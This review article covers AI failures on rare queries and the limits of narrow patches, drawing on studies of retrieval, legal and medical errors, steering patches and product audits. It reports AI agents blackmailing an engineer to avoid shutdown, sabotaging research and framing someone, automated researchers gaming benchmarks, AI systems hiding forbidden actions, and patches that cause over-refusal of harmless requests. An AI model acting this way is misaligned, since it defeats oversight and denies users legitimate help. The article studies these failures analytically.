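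Retrievers do worse when a query describes something without naming it. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) drew subjects at random from Wikidata and used related subjects as queries. For example, the query for a particular church might be a passage about Romanesque architecture. The unmodified Contriever ranked the target among the top 50 of 800 candidates only about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random ordering. Other retrievers did better. The test is harsh, because most people looking for a church would type its name. It is more like the search a patient faces when they can describe some symptoms but have never heard of the disease.

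Better retrieval also doesn't help when the subject is missing from the reference collection. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that looks up information to answer questions about pictures. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when the page had fewer than 100. In a sample of 1,200 failures, 26% involved a subject missing from the collection, and another 12% involved a subject that was in the collection but that the system didn't find.

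Search therefore narrows the gap but does not close it. We can't infer the error rate of a finished product such as AI Overviews from these experiments, because the open web covers far more than Wikipedia and commercial search engines combine several methods. Oumi, an AI company, has tested AI Overviews directly.

### Rare subjects with high stakes

Benchmarks that rank subjects by popularity mostly ask low-stakes questions. PopQA covers people, places, organisations and events, and a wrong answer about a film director, for example, is unlikely to hurt anyone. Far fewer studies have tested questions on rare subjects where a wrong answer could be dangerous.

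*MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested whether models could diagnose rare diseases from real hospital notes. Four medical students checked that each disease in the test appeared in the notes. The models did badly, although earlier studies that used less realistic material had found much better results. According to a summary by Badhe and colleagues, models with publicly available weights missed about 60% of the rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs and symptoms.

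That is a serious failure rate for anyone relying on such a model, but it doesn't show how many of the failures are due to rarity, because rare diseases may also be harder to recognise, for doctors as well as models. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would need to compare them with common diseases that are equally hard to diagnose from the same kind of notes.

In the best comparison in law, *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three models which law applied to the same 100 legal problems in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. They took the problems from Reddit posts about housing, work, family, crime and traffic, and removed anything that revealed where they happened. Lawyers looked up each law and compared it with the model's summary.

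| Place | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Minor hallucinations were errors such as citing the wrong subsection, while major ones misstated the substance of the law. The models almost never invented a whole statute. They usually named a real one but misdescribed its contents, which would be hard for a layperson to notice.

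The Australian results are the most relevant to the tenant with an eviction notice. Of the models' answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, 39% contained a hallucination. All 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, contained one. Curran and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text about state law, but could not examine the training data. The three places also organise their laws differently. California, for example, puts much of the relevant law into a few large codes.

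These models date from late 2024, so the rates are out of date. Sydney is also not an obscure jurisdiction. If the pattern still holds, accuracy may be considerably lower for a small county or a country with little legal text online, but testing this would require repeating the study with current models and smaller places.

Such a study should also word its questions the way people without lawyers would. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that these people often describe their problems in everyday language or start from a popular misconception, and that a model may base its answer on that misconception. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often it happens.

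A query can also be rare because of its language. Badhe and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply in Amharic and Sepedi, two African languages with relatively little text online. They also cite research in which models were more likely to produce unsafe content and to ignore instructions in such languages. Models also did consistently worse on messages in Indian languages typed in the Latin alphabet, which is how many people write them on their phones.

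Amharic is rare in the training text, even though tens of millions of people speak it. The failures Badhe and colleagues describe come from studies done at different times, many of them on older models, so they can't show how large the gap is today.

*MIMIC-RD* and *Place Matters* provide evidence that models make serious errors on specialised questions, but neither calculates how much harm those errors do.

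### Easy questions, asked several ways

Accuracy can also vary between almost identical questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from November, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original prompt and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or images. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam.

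The researchers gave every model each prompt six times and used the results to estimate the chance that it would solve a family of four prompts. Solving a family means answering each prompt four times and getting all 16 answers right. This standard is demanding because if a model gets even one of its six answers to a prompt wrong, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is only one in three.

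The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average score for whole families was 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The actual scores were higher because failures clustered on particular prompts, which some models got wrong every time.

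Each of the top 12 models failed on just one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of the families where it made any errors, and answered the other three correctly in all six attempts. Models from different companies often failed on the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to that prompt in 108 attempts, and 11 to the other three prompts combined.

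A single failed variant is weak evidence of a narrow patch, because Kelly and colleagues found isolated failures of this kind in newly written prompts with no history of publicity. A tester would have to compare many notorious questions with several variants of each and show that models do better on the notorious ones on average. In *Humanity's First Exam*, scores on the originals and the variants differed by at most 4.5 points among the top 12 models, so a much larger advantage for notorious questions would be suspicious.

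The benchmark can't be used for that comparison because it contains no notorious questions. The researchers used failures that people had shared widely on X and Reddit to decide which skills to test, then wrote new prompts. They kept a prompt only if at least one model had failed it and the failure had "shock value", meaning it would look absurd coming from such a capable system. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The questions are also low-stakes, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or mistaking a direction, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

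The choice of prompts illustrates how publicity can influence testing. Google DeepMind researchers built the benchmark around the kind of error that goes viral, and they required that people be able to solve each task without expertise. That requirement would exclude a question about two uncommon drugs, even if a model gave a plausible but wrong answer to it. But the researchers also wrote three variants of every prompt, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted only to fix embarrassing screenshots.

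*Humanity's First Exam* could help detect narrow repairs in later models. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private. At release, results on the published prompts closely matched those on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If later models improve much more on the published prompts than on the private ones, developers probably trained on the published prompts, deliberately or by accident, without improving the underlying skill as much.

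## Repair experiments: whether a fix reaches similar cases

Reporters who retried Google's liver-test queries could test only the repaired product. In a repair experiment, researchers patch a known failure and test the model on the same prompts before and after the patch.

### What a successful patch would do

If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two drugs are safe to take together, a full test of the fix needs four groups of prompts.

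| Prompts | Example | The patch succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| The original failure | The question that got the wrong answer | The model now warns against the combination |
| Variants | The same question with brand names, with spelling mistakes or in Spanish | They improve about as much as the original |
| Harmless look-alikes | A question about two drugs that are safe together | The model still gives a useful answer |
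| Unrelated tasks | Algebra, or summarising a letter | Scores stay about the same |

If the patched model simply refused every question about drug combinations, only the look-alikes would reveal the cost.

Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced AdaTest, an early version of this routine, in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). A language model proposes test sentences similar to ones that another model has already failed. A person picks out the real failures, and the system uses those to propose more sentences. The user then fine-tunes the faulty model on the failures and searches again, partly to catch errors that the repair has introduced. They tried AdaTest on eight tasks, including judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Users were five to ten times more effective at finding bugs with AdaTest than with existing methods, and it helped them fix bugs without adding new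 ones. Later experiments apply the same idea to chatbots, where a repair can do more damage because one model handles every subject.

### Refusals that spread too far

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 cases, 50 from each of eight open models (models that anybody can download), in which the model gave practical help with weapons, hacking or other crimes when it should have refused. Another language model then wrote 29 variations on each prompt. Nineteen were harmful: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten were harmless. Five of these kept the form of the original request but asked for something innocent, and five used its alarming words in an innocent question.

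The researchers tested four patches, all based on activation steering. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations when the model refuses with those when it complies, and treat the difference as a direction that leads towards refusal. Steering shifts the activations in that direction as the model runs, without retraining it. The patches differ mainly in when they do this and how strongly.

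The table gives averages for four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers set during training. The last column shows the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Patch | How it pushes towards refusal | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes refused | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.4% | 1.6% | – |
| AST | Equally on every prompt | 90.2% | 48.5% | −16.5 |
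| CAST | Only on prompts that resemble harmful ones | 72.5% | 19.7% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | With a strength calculated for each prompt | 85.3% | 16.9% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | With a push designed to vanish on harmless prompts | 79.8% | 10.3% | −7.0 |

All four patches extended refusals to most of the harmful prompts, but they also made the models refuse many more harmless ones than before. The results varied a lot between models. With AlphaSteer, Qwen 3B refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and only 5.8% of the harmless look-alikes, whereas Gemma 4B with AST refused 71.6% of the look-alikes.

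Even with AlphaSteer's average results, most of the added refusals would be of harmless requests where harmful ones are uncommon. If 1% of the requests resembling a known failure were harmful, AlphaSteer would refuse about 49 more harmful requests and about 860 more harmless ones per 10,000 than the unpatched model. That could be worthwhile for questions about nerve gas, but it would not be for questions about overdoses, where a parent whose child has swallowed some pills may use much the same words as somebody planning harm.

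General tests can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama 8B's score on MMLU, a test of subject knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but raised the share of look-alikes that the model refused from 2.9% to 29.2%.

The look-alikes also suggest what each patch was reacting to. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the harmful request's form and seldom refused those that shared its words. CAST's losses on Gemma came more from prompts that shared the words. A team that tested only one kind of look-alike could easily have chosen the kind its patch handled well.

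An automatic classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Its labels matched the majority of three human graders on 92.6% of 202 answers. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly labeled other answers as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little higher in both columns. It didn't grade the quality of answers, so a garbled reply to a harmless question counted as a success.

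*PatchBench* provides less evidence on whether patches are too narrow. Its score for harmful prompts combines the original request with its 19 variants, so it can't show whether the patches worked less well on the variants. The unpatched models also refused 30% of these prompts, although each set was built around a request that the model had answered, so rewording alone often changed the outcome. Canesse and colleagues fitted each patch once per model, using many other harmful prompts, and then applied it to all 50 failures. This resembles a general safety update more than a hurried response to one publicized failure.

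### Training on the symptom and training on the reasons

Anthropic has published a repair experiment on its own commercial models. In 2025 the company released tests in which AI models acting as agents in fictional dilemmas sometimes did drastic things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished pretraining before the tests were public, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them.

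The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas that closely resembled the test and showed the assistant behaving well. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sizes are in tokens.

| Further training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
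| Similar dilemmas, where it also reasons about its values | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone improved the model surprisingly little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. Adding the assistant's reasons to the examples helped far more. The advice dataset in the last row worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although it never put the AI itself in a tempting position. In a typical example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the assistant discussed whether they should.

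Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The narrow training also made the test a less reliable measure of safety, because a model that scores 1% after training on near-copies of a test may be safer, or may only have learned what to do in that kind of story. The researchers call such training risky for this reason, though they consider it sensible for a truly narrow problem.

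Something similar seems to have happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the imitation dilemmas. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic had changed many other things by then, so this comparison would be weak evidence without the controlled experiments.

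The advice dataset's effect depended on how its answers were written as well as on their subject. Claude had drafted the answers and then revised each one against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the revision, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Two companies could therefore both say they had trained a model on ethical advice and get very different results.

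The researchers also trained models on texts with no user in them, namely documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. None were written to resemble the blackmail test, but a large, well-made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises. The tools were no use for the exercises, but the model improved slightly faster on the blackmail-style tests, apparently because its training was more varied.

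Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

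The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious repair generalised poorly, and their successes came after they tried many versions of the data. A method can reduce misbehaviour on several unfamiliar tests and still leave plenty of it in the situations agents encounter at work. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experiment, so it doesn't show that the earlier methods failed. But it comes from people who investigate Claude's actual misconduct, and is a good reason not to treat a clean audit as proof that a repair has reached every similar case.

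### Repairing against several tests at once

How many tests a developer uses may matter as much as what the training data contains. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 do all the repairing and retesting for ten kinds of failure in small open models. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, usually more than 150 times for each failure.

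The researchers scored each repair by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. The best repairs closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 40% for claims that a supplied source doesn't support, and 82% for deception. These figures are somewhat inflated by luck, since each is the best of many attempts. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the winning repair beat the unrepaired model for all ten failures, which is more convincing evidence. Most of the repaired models also did better in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the failure.

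Each agent had to improve its scores on three to five different benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues made it hard to neglect one by using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a single zero makes the total zero. A repair that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average is 53%. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their repairs did not generalise.

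A company that turns one embarrassing failure into one automated test, and trains until the model passes, is in much the same position as those agents. It would do better to write several tests of the same fault from different angles and keep one out of training. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs by automated researchers, and one common method was to build training data that imitated the benchmark.

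They disqualified repairs that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions. Such checks can miss a large rise in refusals of harmless requests, as CAST's results on Llama 8B show, so some of the winning repairs may have had side effects that the checks missed.

### How an average hides a rare regression

A patch can also break answers that were fine before. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Safety* that developers usually guard against this by limiting the average damage over a set of safety examples, each a prompt paired with a desirable answer. The damage on an example is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's old probability to its new one. Zero means no change, and a negative number means the answer has become more likely.

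Suppose fine-tuning slightly improves 900 of 1,000 examples, each with a damage of −0.1. The other 100 each have a damage of 0.8, which makes the desirable answer less than half as likely as before. The average damage is (900 × −0.1 + 100 × 0.8) / 1,000, or −0.01, so by this measure the model has become slightly safer, although one example in ten has got much worse.

Entesari and Fazlyab limit the number of badly damaged examples instead:

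share of examples with damage above τ ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so damage may exceed 0.1 on no more than 5% of the examples. The model in the illustration fails because its damage exceeds 0.1 on 10% of them.

A simple count of badly damaged examples is awkward to train against, because it stays the same as an example gets worse and then jumps when the damage passes 0.1. The researchers replace it with a penalty that rises smoothly. With their settings, the penalty is ten times the damage if the damage is positive and zero otherwise, so small improvements elsewhere can no longer cancel out a severe regression. Damage of 0.1 scores 1, and damage of 0.8 scores 8. The penalty is never smaller than the count, so keeping its average below 0.05 also keeps the share of badly damaged examples below 5%. During training, the method leaves each adjustment alone unless it would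 push the model towards the limit too quickly, in which case it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because training estimates the penalty from small batches of examples.

They tested the method on three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, making half of the fine-tuning examples harmful. They report that it consistently outperformed existing defences. This tested resistance to bad training data, and an ordinary patch would be an easier test.

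The method still protects only what is in the safety examples. If questions about drug combinations make up 1% of them, all of those answers could get worse without exceeding a 5% limit. A separate limit for each dangerous subject would prevent this, but only for the subjects someone had thought to include.

### Principles spread and arbitrary facts do not

A reason for refusing blackmail could also lead Claude to refuse sabotage and false accusations, because the same principle covers all three. An arbitrary fact, such as one county's appeal deadline, involves no principle that Claude could apply to other cases.

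Research on editing single facts shows that a correction may spread little even when it should. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) changed a fact by altering a small part of a model's internal numbers, and checked that the change survived rewording and left similar subjects alone. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether related facts changed too. For example, a model that has been taught who somebody's father is should also get that person's siblings right. Across 5,000 edits, the leading methods often failed to make such related facts consistent, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

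Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that as edits accumulated, models forgot earlier ones and eventually lost general abilities. All these experiments used models that are now old, but *PatchBench* doesn't measure how separate repairs interfere with one another, so a similar question remains open for steering. A company that tried to correct errors on rare queries one fact at a time might therefore damage the model well before it finished.

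Training a model to admit ignorance is a broader remedy, and experiments by Chen and colleagues offer some support for it. Their agents closed 39% of the gap for models that answer confidently instead of admitting what they don't know, and the gain carried over to the unseen benchmark.

Filters and query blocks don't change the model, so they apply only to the cases their detectors catch. This may be why crisis banners appear inconsistently.

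### From small open models to commercial products

*PatchBench* also tested the patches on one larger model, the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4-Scout. The patches again made the model refuse more harmful prompts and some harmless ones, but their ranking changed completely. Scout refused only 5.5% of the harmless look-alikes with AST, which had been the least precise patch on the small models, and 25.2% with AlphaSteer, which had been the most precise on average. The trade-off therefore seems likely to exist in larger models too, but figures from a 3-billion-parameter model are not reliable enough to choose a patch for a commercial model or to estimate how many harmless requests it will refuse.

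Other attempts to transfer repairs have had mixed success. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times larger, though even those larger models were small by commercial standards. In an early trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. But in another Anthropic experiment, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the winning method's effect disappeared on the company's production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

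Results also vary among open models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that had found broad improvements after rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness. They reproduced the result on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that newer models had less room to improve and that the training examples weren't good enough to teach those models much. Both problems would probably be worse for an outsider trying to repair a leading commercial model.

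A finished product surrounds the model with a system prompt, filters and often a search engine, any of which can mask or undo a repair. Usually only the developer can run the old and new versions side by side with everything else unchanged. *Teaching Claude Why* is valuable partly because Anthropic made such comparisons on its own models and published a failed repair along with the successful ones. But it concerns ethical conduct, and developers have published nothing as detailed about whether correcting one dangerous medical or legal answer improves the answers to similar questions.

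## Audits of products in use: search answers, medical triage and crisis messages

In an audit, testers put questions to a finished product, with its filters and search engine in place, and grade the answers a user would see. Outsiders can do this without the developer's help, but they can rarely tell which part of the product caused a mistake.

### Search answers on obscure facts

At the request of the New York Times, Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI compiled, such as what year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The newspaper's article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that 85% of the answers were accurate in October and 91% in February. Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the audits. Accuracy improved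 on questions that were mostly too obscure to have attracted complaints, as defenders of current practice would expect from a general improvement.

The answers also became harder to check. According to the article, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, reports that Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 answers because it dropped any whose cited passages it couldn't locate. Only 158 questions had usable answers from both rounds for comparing the two models. The 37% and 56% appear to be shares of all 158 answers, including the wrong ones, so the shares among correct answers would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is still probably too large to be chance.

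An unsupported answer may be true. Oumi counted an overview as unsupported if any claim in it lacked support, and it assumed that Gemini had used only the passages it linked to. Some of those claims may have had a source elsewhere on the linked page. But poor links make wrong answers harder to catch. For example, Google said the Marley museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three links gave no opening date, and another gave both years.

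Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark full of errors that doesn't reflect real searches, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The complaint about AI grading has some merit, since Webb describes a hand check of a sample of only 25 accurate overviews. Errors in the answer key would make Google look worse than it is, but probably not by much. Google prefers its own cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, but Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

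Google is right that the questions are unrepresentative. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that at least one AI model had answered each question wrongly before OpenAI included it, and that OpenAI designed the set for models without web access. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary searches. This also makes the article's figure of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour unreliable. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, but this assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

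A set of obscure facts is more useful for studying rare queries than a set of typical searches would be. Its main weakness is that the stakes are low, since few people will be harmed by a wrong date for a museum's opening. The answer is also usually somewhere on the web, which may not be true of a county's appeal deadline.

Google's spokesperson made a similar objection to a different test, in which a BBC podcaster published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and Google repeated it as fact a day later. The spokesperson replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". The objection is fair in this case, but a company that applied it widely would discount many rare queries, because almost any rare query looks unrealistic by itself.

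### Everyday health searches

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested Google on pregnancy and baby care, a subject where mistakes matter more, using 1,508 queries from a public collection of real Bing searches. Such questions are common but rarely trend, making up 0.05% of the episodes in an archive of Google's trending searches. Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the queries. Human annotators judged 97% of these overviews relevant, but found a medical safeguard, such as a caution, in only 11%. When Google also showed a featured snippet, it was inconsistent with the overview 33% of the time.

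A missing caution is not necessarily a mistake, since a question about when babies get their first tooth probably doesn't need one. Hu and colleagues did not grade the answers against a medical standard. The Bing collection leaves out rare queries to protect privacy, so the audit covers subjects that seldom make the news but misses the rarest questions.

Eight months after Google removed its overviews for two liver queries, Agnoli and colleagues submitted questions to Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They graded the overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer to each question should include or avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These scores can't be compared with Oumi's 91%, because an answer can lose accuracy points for sounding too certain even if its main claim is right.

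For some questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it. The rate for all health searches may well be lower, because this figure covers only questions where the doctors expected a particular error.

Agnoli and colleagues also found that Overviews cited no sources in 17.6% of answers to high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. They assigned the risk levels themselves, by type of question. Length may account for part of the difference, because longer questions also tended to get answers without sources. The typical question had 31 words, which is long for a search. An AI model graded the answers, but in an earlier test it had agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

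Both audits found serious shortcomings in Google's answers to health questions that had mostly received no publicity. Neither audit compared these with answers to publicised questions, and each covered a single period, so they can't show whether Google had neglected these answers or was improving them.

### Medical triage in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health advice, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They tested how well the chatbot judged the urgency of a case, looking mainly for under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires.

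They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They entered each of the 60 versions 16 times, for 960 responses in total, varying the patient's race and sex, any false reassurance or alarm from other people, and obstacles such as poor insurance. Each time, the product had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers.

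ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), a result that made headlines. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, and most of the failures came from one of them. In a supplementary test, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 |
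| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six emergencies, the rate falls to 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers included. Repeating a scenario with small changes also adds much less information than testing a new one.

The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one response, ChatGPT Health described a mildly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then stated that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. A patient might well find this convincing. Adding test results made the advice more accurate across all the clear-cut cases but did not reduce under-triage in the emergencies.

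Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined a safeguard for people with suicidal thoughts, a banner that links to the American crisis line. They tested seven scenarios in two versions each. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only the patient's thoughts and history, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not identified a suicide method than for patients who had.

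When the banner was missing in the scenario with the laboratory results, the product still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors had accepted as a reasonable answer. But the banner is meant to connect people with help immediately.

These results fit the criticism of patching in two ways. The product did well on the emergencies that a tester would think of first, so a quick check would have missed its problems with asthma. And although chatbots' handling of suicidal users had already caused a public controversy, an irrelevant detail was enough to switch off a highly visible safeguard, as one would expect with a narrow patch. OpenAI had described a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that content it should have blocked sometimes got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.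 However, Ramaswamy and colleagues could not see what triggers the banner and had no earlier version to compare, so they could not tell whether a repair had failed to extend to similar cases.

Whether an emergency is textbook or subtle is also separate from how often people ask about the condition. ChatGPT Health did badly on asthma, one of the most common chronic diseases, and perfectly on a torn aorta, which is rare, apparently because a torn aorta has a well-known description while the asthma case was an emergency only because of how it was developing. To separate the effects, a study would need obvious and subtle presentations of both common and rare conditions. If the criticism is right, results should be worst for subtle presentations of rare conditions. Models often miss rare diseases in benchmarks, but this study did not systematically test subtle presentations of them.

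### The same emergencies in other formats

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms don't usually make it choose among four letters. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia investigated how much this requirement had affected the results (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They gave the 60 published vignettes, without the variations in race, reassurance and so on, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. The table shows the under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes, which cover asthma and ketoacidosis with and without test results.

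| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original, without the rules for answering | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten the way a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten the way a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The same patient-style messages therefore produced a rate of 50% or 21%, depending on how the models had to answer. In prose, the models often told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the inhaler did not help. Two of the six models then had to assign this advice to one of the four categories, and they scored it as care within 24 to 48 hours. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage fell into that category. A doctor reviewed two of them and rated both safe and appropriate.

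Requiring models to answer with a letter can also make them look worse. In a smaller experiment with newly written cases, three models recommended emergency care for asthma in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to choose a letter, and in 100% when they could answer freely. The original 52% doesn't measure how often people with emergencies get bad advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, GPT-5-mini, so the better results from larger models do not show that the product was safe. The comparison they suggest, between their 17% and the product's one failure in four on the unvaried vignettes, makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was. On the asthma vignette without test results, it gave the wrong answer in 15 of 16 variations, and the only one it got right happened to be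 the unvaried version.

The reviewing doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed the emergency department. If that doctor is right, 28 of the 33 failures may not have been failures. The other five are harder to dismiss, because they all occurred on the ketoacidosis vignette with test results, for which the six other models recommended the emergency department every time, in every format. The banner results also hold, because whether a banner appears doesn't depend on how answers are scored, and the prompts that did and did not trigger it used the same format.

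### Psychiatric and respiratory emergencies

Other products and models have under-triaged a much smaller share of emergencies than 52%, though mostly on different cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the benchmark used for ChatGPT Health. The paper's own study, run in March and April 2026, used 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each message contained all the facts needed to judge the urgency, and the models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%.

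Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required. The models gave such advice for more than half of the routine cases. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that developers may have trained models to be cautious because of media attention to chatbots and mental health. If so, publicity has had a broad effect, and it harms people whom a chatbot frightens into seeking urgent care they don't need.

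The 23 missed emergencies resemble the asthma case. The models often detected that somebody was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but selected a less urgent option because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other classic sign of an emergency. All 23 answers also came with high stated confidence, so a user would have had no warning that they were wrong.

Newer models were not consistently better at spotting emergencies. In four pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same family, the change ranged from a loss of 3.6 percentage points to a gain of 7.1. Each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these changes amount to one or two cases and can't rule out a modest improvement. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models rather than the consumer apps. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells competing health products.

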